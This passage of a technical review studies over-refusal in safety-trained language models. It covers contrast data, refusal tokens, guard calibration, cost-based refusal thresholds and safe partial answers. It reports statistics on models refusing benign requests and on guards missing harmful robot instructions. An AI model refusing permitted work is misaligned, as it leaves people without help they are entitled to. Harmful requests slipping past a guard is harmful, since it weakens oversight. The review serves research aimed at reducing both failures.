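Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, found this imbalance in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The harmful examples also had similar gradients that lay mostly along a few directions, so their effects added up, while the gradients of ordinary examples were more scattered. Lu and colleagues applied a related measure to 25 harmful prompts and 25 harmless lookalikes and found that the two groups stayed similar throughout safety training. They attribute the similarity to pretraining and found that ordinary fine-tuning did little to reduce it.

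Chen and colleagues based a training method, GOAL, on this account. When the model trains on a benign neighbour with a helpful answer, GOAL removes the part of the gradient that lies along the harmful examples' main directions before updating the weights. It also trains the model to keep its internal representations of harmful prompts and their neighbours apart. To test whether the choice of directions mattered, the researchers ran the gradient removal alone with three different sets of directions. Removing the harmful directions raised the share of OR-Bench's hard prompts that the model answered from 66.0% to 72.0%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 59.7%, and removing the main directions of ordinary prompts lowered it to 51.2%. The gain therefore seems specific to the harmful directions. But GOAL doesn't change the harmful examples' own gradients, so its success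 is only indirect evidence that those gradients cause the false refusals.

The full method answered more benign requests that resembled harmful ones than ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did, and was about as safe. Qwen3-8B, a newer model, had less room to improve because it already answered 96% of XSTest's safe prompts. GOAL raised that share to 98.7%, and ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 96.9%.

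Models seem to hold some of the information needed to separate harmful prompts from their benign neighbours. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Safety Representation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the activations of three models to tell harmful prompts from benign ones, but these classifiers labelled most falsely refused prompts as harmful. Chen and colleagues instead trained classifiers to distinguish harmful prompts from benign neighbours. At layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat's 32 layers, a classifier ranked a random harmful prompt above a random neighbour 86% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. By layer 29 the figure was 68%. Because the distinction is present partway through the model before it fades, there is reason to hope that better training examples could preserve it.

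### Giving harmful examples less weight

If harmful examples pull neighbours towards refusal, a developer might give them less weight. Chen and colleagues tried this in an appendix, using 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary ones and 100 benign neighbours with helpful answers. The table averages false refusals over five tests and gives the share of unsafe answers on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, and on the harmful prompts from Bianchi and colleagues:

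| Training | Benign neighbours refused | Unsafe, JailbreakBench | Unsafe, Bianchi and colleagues' prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples at full weight | 14.5% | 4% | 2.1% |
| Three-quarters weight | 13.1% | 9% | 6.4% |
| Half weight | 12.5% | 14% | 12.2% |
| Full weight, harmful directions removed | 12.6% | 5% | 1.9% |

Halving the weight prevented about two false refusals per hundred neighbours but caused about ten more unsafe answers per hundred harmful requests. On XSTest alone, it prevented no false refusals.

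The same rows are more encouraging for a developer who wants to add weight. Going from half to full weight removed ten unsafe answers per hundred and added only two false refusals, a much better trade-off than the reweighting calculation suggests. However, a fifth of the training set was contrast data, which kept its full weight throughout. The model had also already learned to refuse before this training began, so the harmful examples may mainly have kept it from forgetting. The result may therefore not hold for a developer with 50 wildlife refusals and no answered wildlife questions.

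### Repetitive refusals

Refusals also resemble one another more than ordinary answers do. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, compared about 100,000 answers from each of three safety datasets with 100,000 ordinary answers. One of their measures was entropy,

$$H = -\sum_w p(w)\log_2 p(w),$$

where $p(w)$ is the share of all tokens that are token $w$. A text with entropy $H$ is as varied as one that draws evenly from $2^H$ tokens. Ordinary answers had an entropy of 12.05, equivalent to about 4,200 tokens, while answers in the WildJailbreak dataset had 9.18, equivalent to about 580. WildJailbreak is the extreme case, although the paper's summary presents its figures as typical of safety data. WildGuardMix, at 11.11, was equivalent to about 2,200 tokens.

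One explanation is that a model quickly memorises a stock opening such as "I'm sorry, but" and then overuses it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained a small Llama model on mixtures with a growing share of safety data. They report that false refusals on XSTest rose from 63% with no safety data to 84% when it made up 40% of the mixture. A model with no safety training should not refuse 63% of safe prompts, and the paper defines the measure unclearly, so only the upward trend is informative. The experiment also changed the number and variety of refusals together, so it can't separate their effects. Adding a term to the loss greatly reduced false refusals, but this does little to establish the cause, because the paper describes the term as a penalty on activity concentrated in a few internal directions, while the printed formula rewards such concentration.

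*Refuse without Refusal* provides a cleaner test because it holds the number of examples fixed and changes the answers. Some answers only stated a refusal, some only explained the reasons against the request, and some did both. The table gives the share of XSTest's safe prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered:

| Safety examples | Refusal only | Refusal and reasons | Reasons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 39% | 71% |
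| 512 | 32% | 37% | 75% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 36% | 71% |

With reasons only, quadrupling the safety data did not increase false refusals, and the model still complied with no more than 3% of AdvBench's harmful instructions. On MaliciousInstruct, it complied with 6% of instructions with 256 examples, compared with 2% for plain refusals.

Low variety alone can't explain these results. Adding reasons to a stated refusal presumably makes the answers more varied, yet it helped only at the two larger sizes and hurt at the smallest. The stated refusal seems to cause most of the overrefusal, perhaps because the model can easily reuse it on any prompt. This fits the gradient account, since Chen and colleagues also suggest that harmful examples push the model in such similar directions partly because their answers are repetitive. If a developer adds wildlife examples, answers that explain the problem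 with ivory smuggling may therefore spread to benign requests less than the same apology repeated 500 times.

### Refusing questions about dates

*Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct evidence that refusals of one kind spread to another. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on Alpaca, which contains hardly any refusals, and added up to 2,000 refusals of questions that asked about events after the model's training data ended or were ambiguous about the time they referred to. They then asked the model ordinary trivia questions, which it should have answered.

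With all 2,000 date refusals in the training data, the refusal rate on trivia questions, which the model should answer, rose from about 0% to about 15%. The rate also rose from about 40% to about 50% on other questions that the model should decline, such as incomplete or harmful ones. Both rates had already begun to rise with only 200 date refusals.

Jain and colleagues then added one answerable date question for every refusal, each about an event within the model's training period. This contrast data stopped refusals from spreading to trivia, but it also stopped them from spreading to other questions that the model should decline. A developer might hope that new wildlife refusals will also make the model refuse to help smuggle antiquities. Contrast data might prevent wrongful refusals of the conservation worker's requests but remove that side benefit, so the developer would need to test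 for both.

A question about last week's news is harmless, and Son and colleagues found that knowledge refusals and safety refusals only partly share a mechanism. The 15% figure is therefore a poor predictor for wildlife refusals, but the experiment is valuable because the researchers closely controlled the added data.

CoCoNot is a dataset of requests that a model should decline because they are unsafe or for other reasons, such as being incomplete. It has about 10,000 refusals but only about 1,000 answers to benign requests that resemble the refused ones. Training on the refusals alone raised a model's refusal rate on a separate set of these benign lookalikes from 1.3% to 31.8%. Adding the 1,000 answered requests reduced this to 18.2%. The model still refused 99.2% of the unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on incomplete requests fell from 92.4% to 86.6%.

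### How closely contrast data should match

Ordinary training examples are also requests with answers, so a developer might expect a large enough supply of them to prevent overrefusal. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 Alpaca examples with just 248 contrast examples, which they made by removing the harm from their harmful training prompts. The results are for the same altered version of Llama 3 as before:

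| Test | Before training | 22,000 generic examples | 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday prompts refused (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| OR-Bench hard prompts refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful SORRY-Bench prompts answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

Fine-tuning on matched examples gave far better results on every test of harmless requests than fine-tuning on generic ones, but it also led to between six and seven more unsafe answers per hundred SORRY-Bench prompts. The increase was larger with reinforcement learning, where unsafe compliance on SORRY-Bench was 8.2% with generic examples and 25.3% with matched ones.

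Xue and colleagues write that their method brings false refusals below the original model's level. That holds in only two of their 20 comparisons, and some of the other results in the table are far from it. The generic baseline also looks unusually bad. Bianchi and colleagues used a similar number of Alpaca examples without any loss of general ability, but here the model refused nearly every school maths problem. A better-tuned baseline would probably narrow the gap.

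A comparison among matched sets avoids this difficulty. When the researchers used rewrites that dropped one detail from the original prompts, refusal of Koala prompts rose from 21.1% to 54.6%, and unsafe compliance on SORRY-Bench fell from 8.0% to 3.5%. Contrast data that matched the original prompts slightly less closely protected far fewer harmless requests. By the same logic, a question about which permits a parrot needs at the border would do more to offset a refusal about smuggling parrots than a question about feeding them, which would do little.

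Lu and colleagues' results also suggest that a poor match wastes contrast data. They added 250 safe XSTest prompts with answers to a training set whose 1,000 harmful prompts came from another source. They compared this with their own method, DCR, which uses the same XSTest prompts differently. Before safety training, DCR adjusts the model so that its internal representations of harmful prompts move away from those of harmless lookalikes. The table averages false refusals over four tests other than XSTest:

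| Model | False refusal, no contrast data | With contrast data | With DCR | Unsafe, no contrast data | With contrast data | With DCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22.5% | 22.5% | 11.8% | 28% | 23% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.0% | 22.5% | 12.0% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18.3% | 18.3% | 8.5% | 7% | 9% | 9% |

The added XSTest prompts helped only one of the three models, perhaps because they had little in common with the 1,000 harmful prompts.

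DCR roughly halved false refusals with little or no loss of safety, but with some loss of knowledge. Llama-3-8B's score on difficult science questions dropped from 56% to 51%, and a judge model preferred its answers to those of the ordinary safety-trained version only 46% of the time. Chen and colleagues later tested DCR on three other models and found a much smaller benefit. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on similar data, DCR answered about one percentage point more of the benign neighbours on two models and 2.5 points fewer on the third, and its JailbreakBench scores were lower on all three. Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they may not have tuned DCR as carefully as its inventors, but the original gains don't carry over to every model.

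### Pairs on either side of a boundary

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse political manipulation while still answering other questions about politics. This resembles the tail problem because in both cases the developer wants a strict rule within one subject and no change elsewhere.

After training on about 40,000 refusals alone, the model refused 84.8% of manipulative political requests, up from 9.5%. It also refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2%, although few of those prompts concern politics. Unsafe answers on three general tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, but that gain can't be separated from the model's new tendency to refuse anything that sounded dangerous.

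The researchers then generated pairs of prompts on the same topic with different aims. A pair might contain a request for a message that frightens pensioners out of voting and a request to explain how pensioners can register. In one comparison, they added about 5,000 of the harmless halves to a set of some 32,000 refusals and tested the model on 1,539 new pairs:

| Training data | Harmless half refused | Harmful half refused |
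|---|---|---|
| Without harmless halves | 32.9% | 91.9% |
| With harmless halves | 4.2% | 87.7% |

Contrast data prevented about 29 false refusals per hundred harmless prompts and let through about four more of every hundred harmful ones. The model had become better at telling the two apart, since its odds of refusal fell by a factor of 11 on harmless prompts and only 1.6 on harmful ones. If it had only become more permissive, the odds would have fallen by the same factor on both.

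The source of the answers may also affect false refusals. In a separate test, the researchers added about 5,000 general examples with answers taken from an existing dataset. Replacing those answers with Qwen3-8B's own, after an automatic check, lowered false refusals on XSTest from 15.2% to 5.2%, but unsafe answers rose modestly. The automatic check was also new, so the change of source may not explain all of the improvement.

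All these results come from one subject, political manipulation, and mostly from one model. Whether a request is manipulative depends on intent, which the prompt often reveals. Contrast pairs about pet tortoises would be harder to learn from if the harmful and benign requests differed only in the species.

### Near and far from the added harm type

No published study appears to have compared false refusals across harm types to see whether they cluster around those with the most refusal examples. Such clustering is plausible because Zhang and colleagues found that falsely refused prompts lie close to harmful ones. A model trained on 5,000 fraud refusals and 50 wildlife refusals should wrongly refuse more questions about banks than about tortoises, since the fraud examples would lie close to a wider range of harmless prompts.

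The available experiments suggest that added refusals have both a local and a general effect on benign requests. Xue and colleagues found more false refusals on prompts closer to the harmful training examples, which is evidence of a local effect. Training on political refusals also led to false refusals on XSTest, and training on date refusals led to them on trivia, which suggests a general effect. The general effect can be large. López-Ávila and colleagues measured false refusal rates of 33% on neighbouring political prompts in one run and 74% on XSTest in another. The runs used different sets of refusals, so the two rates can't be compared directly, but false refusals clearly spread beyond politics.

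Even if common harm types have the most false refusals in total, each added refusal could do more damage in a rare one. Suppose the training data contains 5,000 fraud refusals and 5,000 harmless fraud questions with answers, but only 50 of each for wildlife trafficking. If the model learns separate odds for each topic, adding 500 refusals to each multiplies the odds of refusal by 1.1 for fraud and by 11 for wildlife. If the model used to refuse a harmless question 5% of the time, it would now refuse it 5.5% of the time for fraud and 37% of the time for wildlife. Also adding 500 harmless wildlife questions with answers would bring the wildlife rate back to 5%. Real models share features across topics, so the rise for wildlife would probably be smaller, with some of it appearing in other topics.

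A developer adding 500 wildlife refusals should therefore plan for a similar number of contrast examples. Jain and colleagues prevented refusals from spreading to benign requests with one contrast example per refusal, but a good deal of overrefusal remained with one per ten. The safest way to write these examples is probably to make the smallest change that turns each harmful prompt into a benign one. "How do I get these ivory carvings through customs without a permit?" could become "Which permits do I need to take these antique ivory carvings through customs?" Tests for false refusal should also include requests as far from wildlife as school maths.

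## Calibrating refusal by harm type and replacing refusal with partial answers

Contrast data can teach a model to distinguish a smuggler's request from a conservation worker's, but some requests will still be ambiguous. The developer has to decide how probable harm must be before the model refuses. The right cut-off may differ between harm types, and applying it requires a reliable estimate of the probability of harm for each type.

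### Calibration within a harm type

A guard model is calibrated if 80% of the requests that it rates as 80% likely to be harmful really are harmful. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts requests into bins by their stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and the true share of harmful requests. For harm type $k$, including its benign neighbours,

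$$\text{ECE}_k = \sum_m \frac{n_{km}}{n_k}\,\big|\bar y_{km} - \bar p_{km}\big|,$$

where $n_k$ is the number of requests, $n_{km}$ the number in bin $m$, $\bar p_{km}$ their average stated probability and $\bar y_{km}$ the share that are harmful. Published studies usually compare the model's confidence in its chosen label with its accuracy instead, but the idea is the same.

A guard can have no calibration error overall and a large one on a tail type. In this invented example, it gives only two scores:

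| Stated probability | Fraud requests that are harmful | Wildlife requests that are harmful | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 779 of 950 (82%) | 21 of 50 (42%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |
| 10% | 85 of 950 (9%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

The guard model's overall expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but its ECE is 1.5 percentage points on fraud and 29 on wildlife. It rates many benign wildlife questions as dangerous and many trafficking requests as fairly safe.

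Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found large gaps of this kind on BeaverTails. Qwen3-8B estimated whether each answer was unsafe, and the researchers grouped the requests into topics by similarity rather than by named harm type. The squared gap between stated and true rates averaged 0.047 across topics but reached 0.552 on the worst one, equivalent to constant errors of about 22 and 74 percentage points. Correcting the scores topic by topic lowered the average to 0.011 and the worst topic to 0.068. The researchers don't report BeaverTails results for a single correction fitted to all topics together. On PopQA, a set of trivia questions, such a correction left the worst topic at 0.436, while correcting by topic lowered it to 0.090.

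Even correction by topic, called multicalibration, favours large groups. It only guarantees that a group's squared error is below a constant $\alpha$ divided by the group's share of the data. With $\alpha = 0.005$, a fraud group with 95% of the data could be off by about 7 percentage points, while a wildlife group with 5% could be off by about 32 points.

A developer with few wildlife examples will also struggle to measure calibration error. Fifty requests spread evenly over ten bins leave five in each. In a bin with a true rate of 50%, a perfectly calibrated guard would appear off by 19 points on average.

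Errors can also cancel out within a topic. In a test of factual accuracy by Fedorova and colleagues, a model's stated confidence in its answers about computer security averaged 76.1%, and 74.7% of those answers were right. But the model was right only 50.0% of the time when it had considered several plausible answers in its written reasoning, and 90.6% of the time otherwise. Scores for wildlife trafficking could similarly be right on average but too high for adverts for legal tortoises and too low for requests for help avoiding a permit.

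### How well calibrated guard models are

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 datasets and found that most were overconfident. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for judging prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for judging answers (MD-Judge). A guard's calibration could vary widely between datasets. For example, WildGuard's ECE was 5.0% on XSTest and 33.8% on a moderation dataset from OpenAI.

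Newer guards are not all better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan et al., 2026) reports an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 13.8% for Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate guards in its comparison, and 8.75% for the paper's own LLaDA-Guard. Most guards read a text and then predict the word "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard instead hides parts of the text and tests whether it can fill them in better by assuming the text is safe or by assuming it is unsafe. It correctly passed 87.9% of harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding wording, compared with 77.0% for WildGuard.

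Both studies give results by dataset, not by harm type. Apart from the topic clusters in BeaverTails, there seems to be no published evidence on whether guards are worse calibrated on tail types.

A common fix is temperature scaling, which divides the guard's raw score by a constant $T$ before converting it to a probability. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that this reduced the ECE of a guard that outputs only a label from 4.3% to 1.5%. But temperature scaling can only move a probability towards or away from 50%, not across it. The wildlife scores in the example need a separate correction because scaling can't turn 80% into 42%.

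That correction also depends on what share of wildlife requests are harmful in ordinary use. LLaDA-Guard's formula assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. If only 1% of real wildlife requests are harmful, a score of 90% from this formula should be lowered to about 8%, using the same arithmetic as logit adjustment.

### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose that a request has probability $p$ of being harmful, a false refusal costs $c_F$, and unsafe compliance costs $c_U$. Refusing has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_F$, and answering has an expected cost of $p\,c_U$. Refusal is the cheaper choice when

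$$p\,c_U > (1-p)\,c_F, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_U}.$$

With $c_F = 1$, the threshold is 0.2 if $c_U = 4$ and 0.01 if $c_U = 99$. The model should therefore answer a request with a 10% chance of being harmful if the harm is a minor scam ($c_U = 4$), but refuse it if the harm is much worse ($c_U = 99$).

The rule works only if $p$ is accurate near the threshold, which is hard to check for severe, rare harms. If a tester finds no harmful requests among $n$ that scored below the threshold, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 requests, while 50 can only show that it is below about 6%.

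A refusal threshold implies how much worse an unsafe answer is than a false refusal, even if developers never choose that ratio. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) sets thresholds for guard classifiers by maximising the sum of the share of harmful prompts caught and the share of harmless ones let through. A calibrated guard then refuses whenever $p$, its estimated probability that a prompt is harmful, exceeds the overall share of harmful prompts in the data. If that share is 20%, the method treats an unsafe answer as four times as bad as a false refusal, and if it is 1%, as 99 times as bad. The ratio depends only on the share of harmful prompts in the dataset, regardless of how severe the harm is.

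*The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) uses error rates to calculate how much worse an unsafe answer must be than a false refusal to justify extra refusals. Attaching an image raised three models' false refusals on borderline questions by 51, 34 and 23 percentage points and reduced unsafe compliance by 18, 5 and 6 points. If 1% of such requests are harmful, the extra refusals are justified only if an unsafe answer is at least 280, 670 or 380 times as bad as a false refusal, respectively. If 10% are harmful, the ratios drop to about 26, 61 and 35. False refusals rose in all ten OR-Bench categories, so the added caution was not limited to the most dangerous subjects.

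Another approach is to set a limit on harm and find the threshold that respects it. *CORA* (2026) does this for AI agents that operate mobile phones. With $n$ labelled actions, it picks the most permissive threshold for which

$$\frac{\text{harmful actions allowed} + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

If new actions resemble the labelled ones, the expected rate of harmful actions is then at most $\alpha$, even if the scores are badly calibrated. But the guarantee covers the average over all actions, so the rate could be much higher for a rare type. A separate threshold for each type would fix this but needs more data. With 50 labelled wildlife requests, the left-hand side can't go below 1/51, or about 2%, so no threshold could guarantee a limit of 1%.

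Changing a guard's threshold doesn't help much when its scores don't separate harmful requests from harmless ones. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) reset several guards' thresholds for robot instructions instead of chat prompts. This fixed most of the problem where the scores separated the two groups well. When the harm was only implied, 50% to 90% of harmful runs still got past each guard at a false alarm rate of 1% to 3%. Allowing about 10% false alarms cut this to between 13% and 62%.

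### Severity and equal protection

If harms differ in severity, a developer who follows the cost rule should not aim for equal refusal rates. The developer should set a lower refusal threshold for questions about nerve agents than for questions about counterfeit concert tickets, and the model will then refuse more harmless chemistry questions than harmless ticket questions. The harm from a false refusal also varies. A person in distress who is refused may lose more than a novelist who has to rephrase a question about a robbery.

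Calibrating refusal by harm type is difficult because it requires knowing how severe each harm is. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

Yu and colleagues also propose multiplying the rate of unsafe compliance by how common each kind of request is. The table applies this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, using request frequencies from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The last column is recalculated from the other two, because two of the published products don't match their inputs:

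| Harm type | Harmful requests refused | Share of all requests | Harmful requests answered per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

These figures could help a developer decide where more work would prevent the most unsafe answers. They are a poor guide to setting refusal thresholds, because answering a trafficking request is no less harmful when such requests are rare.

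The case for equal protection is strongest where the cost rule justifies errors that arise because the guard can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose that 10% of wildlife requests are harmful and the guard, unable to tell which, assigns each a 10% probability of harm. The guard is perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of 0.2 it lets through every request from a smuggler, which is the right decision under the cost rule given the guard's information. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 blocks every conservation worker instead. Either way, one group suffers all the consequences of the guard's inability to tell the requests apart. People threatened by a rare harm have as good a claim to protection as the victims of bank fraud, and a developer who accepts that claim has to improve the guard's ability to identify harmful wildlife requests as well as choose a threshold.

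Equal protection is also a useful check on developers' estimates of harm, which may be too low for people they seldom hear from. Hate speech against one group should normally count as just as harmful as hate speech against another, so a difference in refusal rates needs an explanation. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* adjusts its comparison of demographic groups for differences in the prompts about them, since a raw gap might only mean that the prompts about one group were more toxic.

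A developer can combine the two principles by setting refusal thresholds according to how much harm each kind of error does, and also capping both error rates within every harm type. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which edits a small part of a model's weights to make it refuse particular categories of request, caps one of these rates. It counts a result as usable only if the model refuses at most 10% of benign prompts, and it checks this separately for 30 combinations of model and category. Most of its own results met the limit, while two rival methods often exceeded it.

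### Separate thresholds with refusal tokens

A chat model doesn't normally output a probability of harm that a developer could compare with a threshold. Jain and colleagues added such a score by training a model to begin each response with a special token that marks it as a refusal or an answer. The model refuses if the probability of the refusal token exceeds the threshold, so a developer can change how often the model refuses by adjusting the threshold, without retraining.

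They also trained a version with a different refusal token for each category of request in CoCoNot, so each category could have its own threshold. Lowering the thresholds for two weak categories raised correct refusals from 85.2% to 90.1% in one and from 85.6% to 93.6% in the other. Refusals of harmless contrast prompts rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. With one global threshold, the model refused 22.8% of the contrast prompts.

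Separate thresholds add false refusals only in categories where the model refuses too few harmful prompts. A global threshold low enough to help those categories also makes the model stricter in categories where it already refuses nearly everything it should. However, the 11.9% figure is an average over all contrast prompts, so the increase may be larger in some categories. If the prompts were spread evenly over five categories and the whole increase came from two of them, the false refusal rate in those two would have risen by an average of 0.75 points, which is still small.

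This is the best direct evidence for controlling refusal by category, but only one of CoCoNot's five categories is about safety. A model can probably tell an incomplete question from a dangerous one more easily than it can tell wildlife trafficking from other smuggling. If it gives a wildlife trafficking request the fraud token, lowering the wildlife threshold doesn't affect that request. A developer with 50 wildlife examples would also have to divide them between teaching the model the wildlife token and choosing its threshold.

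In *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control*, Alagharu, Singh and colleagues (2026) later extracted an activation direction for each category from a version of Llama 3 8B trained with the category tokens. A small classifier decides for each prompt whether to steer the model towards refusal or away from it. They report fewer false refusals and more correct ones across several benchmarks. Joad and colleagues found that steering along any category's direction increased both false and correct refusals, but they steered every prompt the same way. The classifier may therefore explain more of the improvement than the separate directions do.

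Refusal thresholds may also need to be set separately for each model. *RISA* (2026), which inspects a model's first response and decides whether to change it, found that raising the refusal threshold slightly reduced overrefusal but could also reduce safety. It concludes that a single hand-picked threshold can't replace calibration for each model.

### Rewarding safe partial answers

All these methods treat refusing and answering as the only choices. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to use a third, which they call a safe completion. It gives general information but leaves out the details that would make harm easier. In the supervised stage, the model learns to choose between a full answer, a safe partial answer, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, the reward for each response is

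$$r = h \times s,$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, both between 0 and 1. A response that fully follows the written policy for its category gets $s = 1$, a minor or borderline violation gets something in between, and a severe or definite violation gets 0. A refusal can earn some reward for helpfulness if it explains itself and suggests something useful.

This favours partial answers. Suppose a full answer to a risky question has $h = 1$ and $s = 0.2$, a polite refusal has $h = 0.4$ and $s = 1$, and a general overview has $h = 0.7$ and $s = 0.9$. Their rewards are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.63, respectively.

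In Yuan and colleagues' controlled comparison with refusal training, safety improved mainly on ambiguous illicit requests and malicious hate requests. It fell slightly on openly malicious illicit requests, but the failures there were probably less severe. Safe responses also became more helpful in all four harm categories, especially when the request was malicious, because the model offered warnings and alternatives instead of only refusing.

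Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy broadly agreed. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of responses from the new training as safe, compared with 87% from refusal training. They found the new model's response more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time, and the rest were ties.

The remaining failures also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% for the older o3. These two models differ in much more than safety training, though. In the controlled comparison on the same prompts, safety was unchanged and helpfulness rose by about half a point on a four-point scale.

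### Whether partial answers remove the need for balance

A partial answer makes mistakes about a request less costly, which should help most with types that the model understands poorly. Suppose that the costs are as follows:

| | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0 | 4 |
| Partial answer | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Refusal | 1 | 0 |

If the model can only answer fully or refuse, it should refuse when $p$ is above 20%. If it can also give a partial answer, it should answer fully when $p$ is below about 5%, refuse when $p$ is above 67%, and give a partial answer in between. Suppose the model wrongly estimates a 30% chance that the conservation worker's question is harmful and a 10% chance that the smuggler's is. Without the partial option, it refuses the conservation worker, for a loss of 1, and helps the smuggler, for a loss of 4. With it, the model gives both a partial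 answer, for a loss of 0.2 on the conservation worker's question and 0.4 on the smuggler's.

Partial answers can also help when the model lacks a relevant fact. A model that doesn't know whether a tortoise is a protected species can explain how to check and what paperwork a sale requires, which gives a legal seller most of what they need without helping a trafficker much. Similarly, a model that doesn't know when a novel came out can summarize its first chapter, which is fairly useful and probably doesn't infringe copyright.

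However, the model still has to notice that a request might be harmful. If it gives the smuggler's request only a 3% chance of being harmful, it will answer in full under either system. It also has to know which details are dangerous, and this may be harder to learn from 50 examples than when to refuse. For example, a model could decline to help with smuggling ivory and then explain, in its general advice, how traffickers disguise it as mammoth tusk.

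The reward doesn't fully account for differences in severity either. A definite violation gets zero whether it concerns counterfeit tickets or nerve agents. If a full answer earns 1 when the grader accepts it and 0 when it doesn't, and a partial answer always earns 0.7, the model earns the most on average by answering fully whenever the chance of a violation is below 30%, whichever the subject. OpenAI can compensate by writing a stricter policy for nerve agents, so that the grader accepts fewer details.

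Harm types therefore still need balancing, but in different respects. For wildlife, the developer needs enough prompts for the model to practise on, a clear written policy, and a grader that recognises the dangerous details. Yuan and colleagues did not vary the share of any harm type, so we can't tell from their results whether partial answers reduce how many examples a tail type needs.

Researchers could test this by training models on 50 and on 500 wildlife prompts, trying both refusal training and safe completions at each size. They would have to measure helpfulness as well as refusals, because a model that gave every conservation worker vague advice about protected species would have a false refusal rate of zero.
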